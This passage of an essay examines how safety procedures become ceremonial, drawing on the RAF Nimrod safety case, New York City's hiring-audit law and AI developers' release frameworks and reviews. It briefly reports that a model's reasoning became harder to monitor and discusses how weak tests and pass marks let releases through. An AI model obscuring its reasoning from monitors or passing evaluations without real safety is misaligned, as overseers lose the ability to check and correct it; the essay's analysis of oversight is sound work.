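An investigator can detect an ignored policy by comparing the rule with what the company did. A useless policy is much harder to detect, because the rule, the test log and the decision are all consistent. The investigator would have to know whether models that solve few tasks are less dangerous, which would require a better test or evidence from attacks that haven't happened yet. The Illinois audits won't help, because they check only compliance. The developer's staff may also believe in the test, in which case there would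 be no incriminating emails.

In this example, the test does decide which models Alder sells, so Alder's compliance isn't strictly ceremonial. The two problems merge when a test is so easy that every model passes, because Alder can then follow its rule exactly for years without the rule ever affecting a release.

Efforts to stop companies ignoring a policy can also make the policy less useful. Inspectors find uniform rules easiest to enforce, such as a requirement to use a fixed set of 100 tasks. But models change quickly, and a task set kept the same to make inspection easier may soon measure nothing of interest. Depositing a new set for each model would reduce this problem.

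### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that writing the safety case became a matter of paperwork.

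The review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces how the fatal hazard got through three organisations:

1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hot pipe was among them. It deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained.
2. The customer, a team at the Ministry of Defence, failed to read the reports carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the hot pipe "tolerable".
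3. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the operators at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The failures went beyond ceremony, because BAE's silence about the unfinished work was deceptive and the "tolerable" rating was a bad mistake. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe helps to explain why they lasted so long. People who shared it had little reason to read hundreds of pages that they expected only to confirm it, and each organisation could rely on another's signature.

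The fleet's flying record was also weak evidence for the assumption. Even if a fleet has flown for 30 years without a particular kind of accident, the rule of three only puts the upper limit on its rate at about one every ten years. Part of the record also predated changes to the aircraft and how it was used. BAE's predecessor added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it infers from a model's year of safe use as a chatbot that the model will be safe as an agent with internet access.

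Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble is asking people to argue that a system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides, she writes that people can always find a way to argue this, whether or not it is true. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove that a system is safe will focus on the evidence for its safety and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake-up call", but someone already convinced that the aircraft was safe would see the burst duct only as something to repair. Leveson concludes that authorities should not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe.

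However, she overstates the Nimrod inquiry's findings when she claims in her slides that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws going back to 1969, years of budget cuts and reorganisation, and the poor quality of this particular safety case. He concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft, and he calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the aircraft was safe, and involving the people who fly and maintain it.

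Leveson's point about confirmation bias still holds after this correction, and some supporters of safety cases accept it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the criticism credible, though they reject others, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes that engineers stop after each step of the argument to look for evidence that a claim is false, and for reasons why the evidence given for it doesn't support it even if the claim is true.

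The Nimrod team could have found reasons to doubt that the aircraft was safe. The fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s were evidence against any claim that fuel was unlikely to reach the pipe, and the new refuelling equipment was a reason to doubt that the 30-year record still applied. Hawkins' method requires teams to write such doubts down, but a team that is sure of the answer can fill in the "challenges" page as mechanically as the other pages, without taking the doubts seriously.

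Outside inspectors had missed the same weakness before. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway inspector's evidence to the Ladbroke Grove train crash inquiry, which reported in 2001. The inspector said that auditors of railway safety cases tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Power had described nearly the same problem four years earlier.

### Hiring audits in New York City

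A disclosure rule can also fail because outsiders can't tell who has complied, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to score or rank job applicants have had to get a yearly independent audit of it for race and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices as job seekers would, about five months after the law took effect. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

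Those figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. Two companies could use the same product, and only the one that gave its scores more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

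An employer without a published audit might therefore have no such software, or rely on it too little for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done an audit and kept it private because it disliked the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. With 18 audits, the compliance rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used covered software, but 6% if 300 did.

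The published audits compare how often the software advances different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above that. Perhaps the software was fair, but employers with bad ratios had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

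The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing its handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to a software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years, which is not surprising because applicants can't easily complain about software that nobody told them about.

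AI developers have a similar freedom to decide whether a duty applies. When a developer doesn't publish the safety case that a dangerous model would need, the model may be harmless, or the developer may have judged its abilities too leniently. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about this kind of question over GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the remedy is to require a record whether or not the duty applies. If New York employers who considered their software outside the law had to file a short, signed statement explaining why, failing to file would be a violation, and regulators could investigate statements that were false. A developer could file a similar statement for each threshold it concludes a model hasn't reached.

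### Five routes to ceremony in AI releases

A developer can make its release procedure ceremonial without saying anything false. The simplest way is to choose a pass mark that an early snapshot of the model already meets. No developer is publicly known to have done this in 2025 or 2026, but outsiders would have had little chance of noticing, because developers don't publish dated scores for every snapshot. In the closest public case, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, though it may have met the old standard anyway.

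Testing can also become ceremonial when the test is too weak for any model to fail. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 after concluding that it lacked long-range autonomy, though the company had no definitive test for that ability. OpenAI disclosed this weakness, and the case doesn't prove that its procedure was ceremonial. A developer can check whether a test is strong enough by running it on a model known to have the ability. If the test doesn't detect the ability in that model, it should not count.

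Timing matters too, because people who have already committed to a decision tend to look for arguments that support it. The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years when engineers began to argue that it was safe to fly. No public document appears to show that an AI developer in 2025 or 2026 fixed a launch date and only then wrote its safety reasons. The relevant evidence is inside the companies, which don't publish early launch plans or drafts of their reports. For example, OpenAI published its reasons on Astra late, but its staff may have written them weeks earlier.

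Template wording is easier to look for. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to follow the same mechanical format, and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. The documented case is OpenAI's use of "sufficiently minimize" where a pass mark should be, in both its 2025 and 2026 frameworks. Nobody appears to have shown that a developer copied its reasons for releasing one model from another model's record. Anyone with two system cards could check by removing the models' names from a justification and seeing whether it fits both models equally well. Some repetition is worthwhile, such as Anthropic's admission in several documents that automated research was getting harder to rule out.

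Finally, a reviewer may depend on the developer. Such dependence is well documented, but its effect on reviews isn't. METR needed Anthropic's invitation for its 2026 review, and Anthropic redacted key evidence, but nothing public suggests that METR softened its conclusions. Independent review failed on the Nimrod, where QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was supposed to question BAE's work but took an approach that Haddon-Cave called "fundamentally lax and compliant". A developer could reduce the risk by letting someone else choose the reviewer and by committing to a second review before reading the first.

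### Signs that a procedure still matters

It usually takes a series of releases to show whether a procedure affects decisions. The most direct sign is that the procedure has stopped or changed a release. OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra is a good example because it followed a public finding. The company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger step but is harder to interpret without a published pass mark.

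How often a review refuses is a poor test of whether it works, because a developer that takes safety seriously will find and fix most problems before the review. If a working review needs to stop only one release in 50, the chance that it approves ten in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A ceremonial review would approve all ten as well, so ten straight approvals are weak evidence that a review is ceremonial. They would be fairly strong evidence if a working review would stop or change one release in five, because the chance of ten straight approvals would then be only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

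To tell a working review from a ceremonial one, an outsider needs to see what happened before the review. A log of problems that staff fixed because they expected to fail would show that the review had an effect, even if the reviewers never refused a model. A developer could also test its reviewers by occasionally sending them, without warning, the results of a model that should fail and recording whether they noticed. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a review works, since a company can submit versions it never planned to sell.

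Publishing unwelcome results is another sign that the practices are more than ceremonial. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk, with no obvious benefit to either company. This is encouraging compared with New York's hiring audits, which were nearly spotless. But both companies released the models. The disclosures are evidence that the reports are honest, not that anyone would have acted on them. A report that a model had failed a pass mark, together with what the company did next, would be much more informative.

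The third sign is that outsiders can reproduce the verdict. The developer gives them the criterion and the raw results, withholds its own conclusion, and sees whether they reach the same one. New York's inspections failed this check. The city found one problem in 32 companies, while the state found at least 17 in the same companies. Outsiders couldn't run the check on Astra's safeguards because OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark for them.

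Everyone can agree that a model passed a useless test, so reproducing the verdict won't show that the test is useless. Comparing the developer's predictions with what happens later can. Alder predicted in its record that it would notice a stolen account within a day, so it could stage a theft and time how long its staff take to notice. The Hugging Face break-in was a much more harmful check of the same kind. OpenAI then built a new test from it, so the episode looks like an honest failure followed by a repair. If OpenAI had kept using only the old tests, knowing what they had missed, those tests would have been close to becoming ceremonial.

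### Can a ceremony turn into a real constraint?

Adopting a procedure may be worthwhile even before everyone intends to follow it. An executive can overrule a safety engineer who says that a model worries her. If she can point to a published policy that requires another test, the executive has to publicly break a promise to overrule her. The company will also hire people to run the procedure, and they are likely to care about it more than the people who approved it for show. Outsiders can quote the policy too. On this view, critics who demand sincerity from the start would give up commitments that companies might have come to honor.

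Some of the evidence supports this. Anthropic credits its early policy with getting safety work finished. OpenAI defined its Critical level before any of its models was close to reaching it, and that level later changed how the company handled Astra. California can now penalize companies for breaking promises that were originally voluntary.

Britain's military safety cases also improved on paper after the Nimrod inquiry. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and set up a new regulator in April 2010. It rejected the proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". The regulator's guidance, *MASSC Issue 3*, now includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that New York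 City has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

But ceremonial practices don't reliably become real constraints on their own. The military tightened its rules after 14 people died, although the rail inquiry had described many of the same weaknesses five years before the accident. New York's officials promised to improve after another government body audited them. California's legislature, rather than the developers, made the frameworks binding. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its commitment to pause before ever having to follow it. Anthropic's account of how its policy helped insiders is plausible, but it comes from the company itself.

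A ceremonial practice can also do harm while people wait for it to improve. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in parts of the military because they gave people a false sense of security. Someone who might have asked about the hot pipe could assume an expensive document had dealt with it. An AI company's customers and regulators could easily assume the same of a 190-page system card.

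The argument for symbolic commitments is therefore strongest when the commitment is precise and someone outside the company can insist on it. Alder's head of red teaming can point to a limit of 20 tasks and to a copy of it the company can't alter. Someone at Birch with the same worry can only ask whether the safeguards are "suitable", and the people who want to launch on Thursday will tell her they are.
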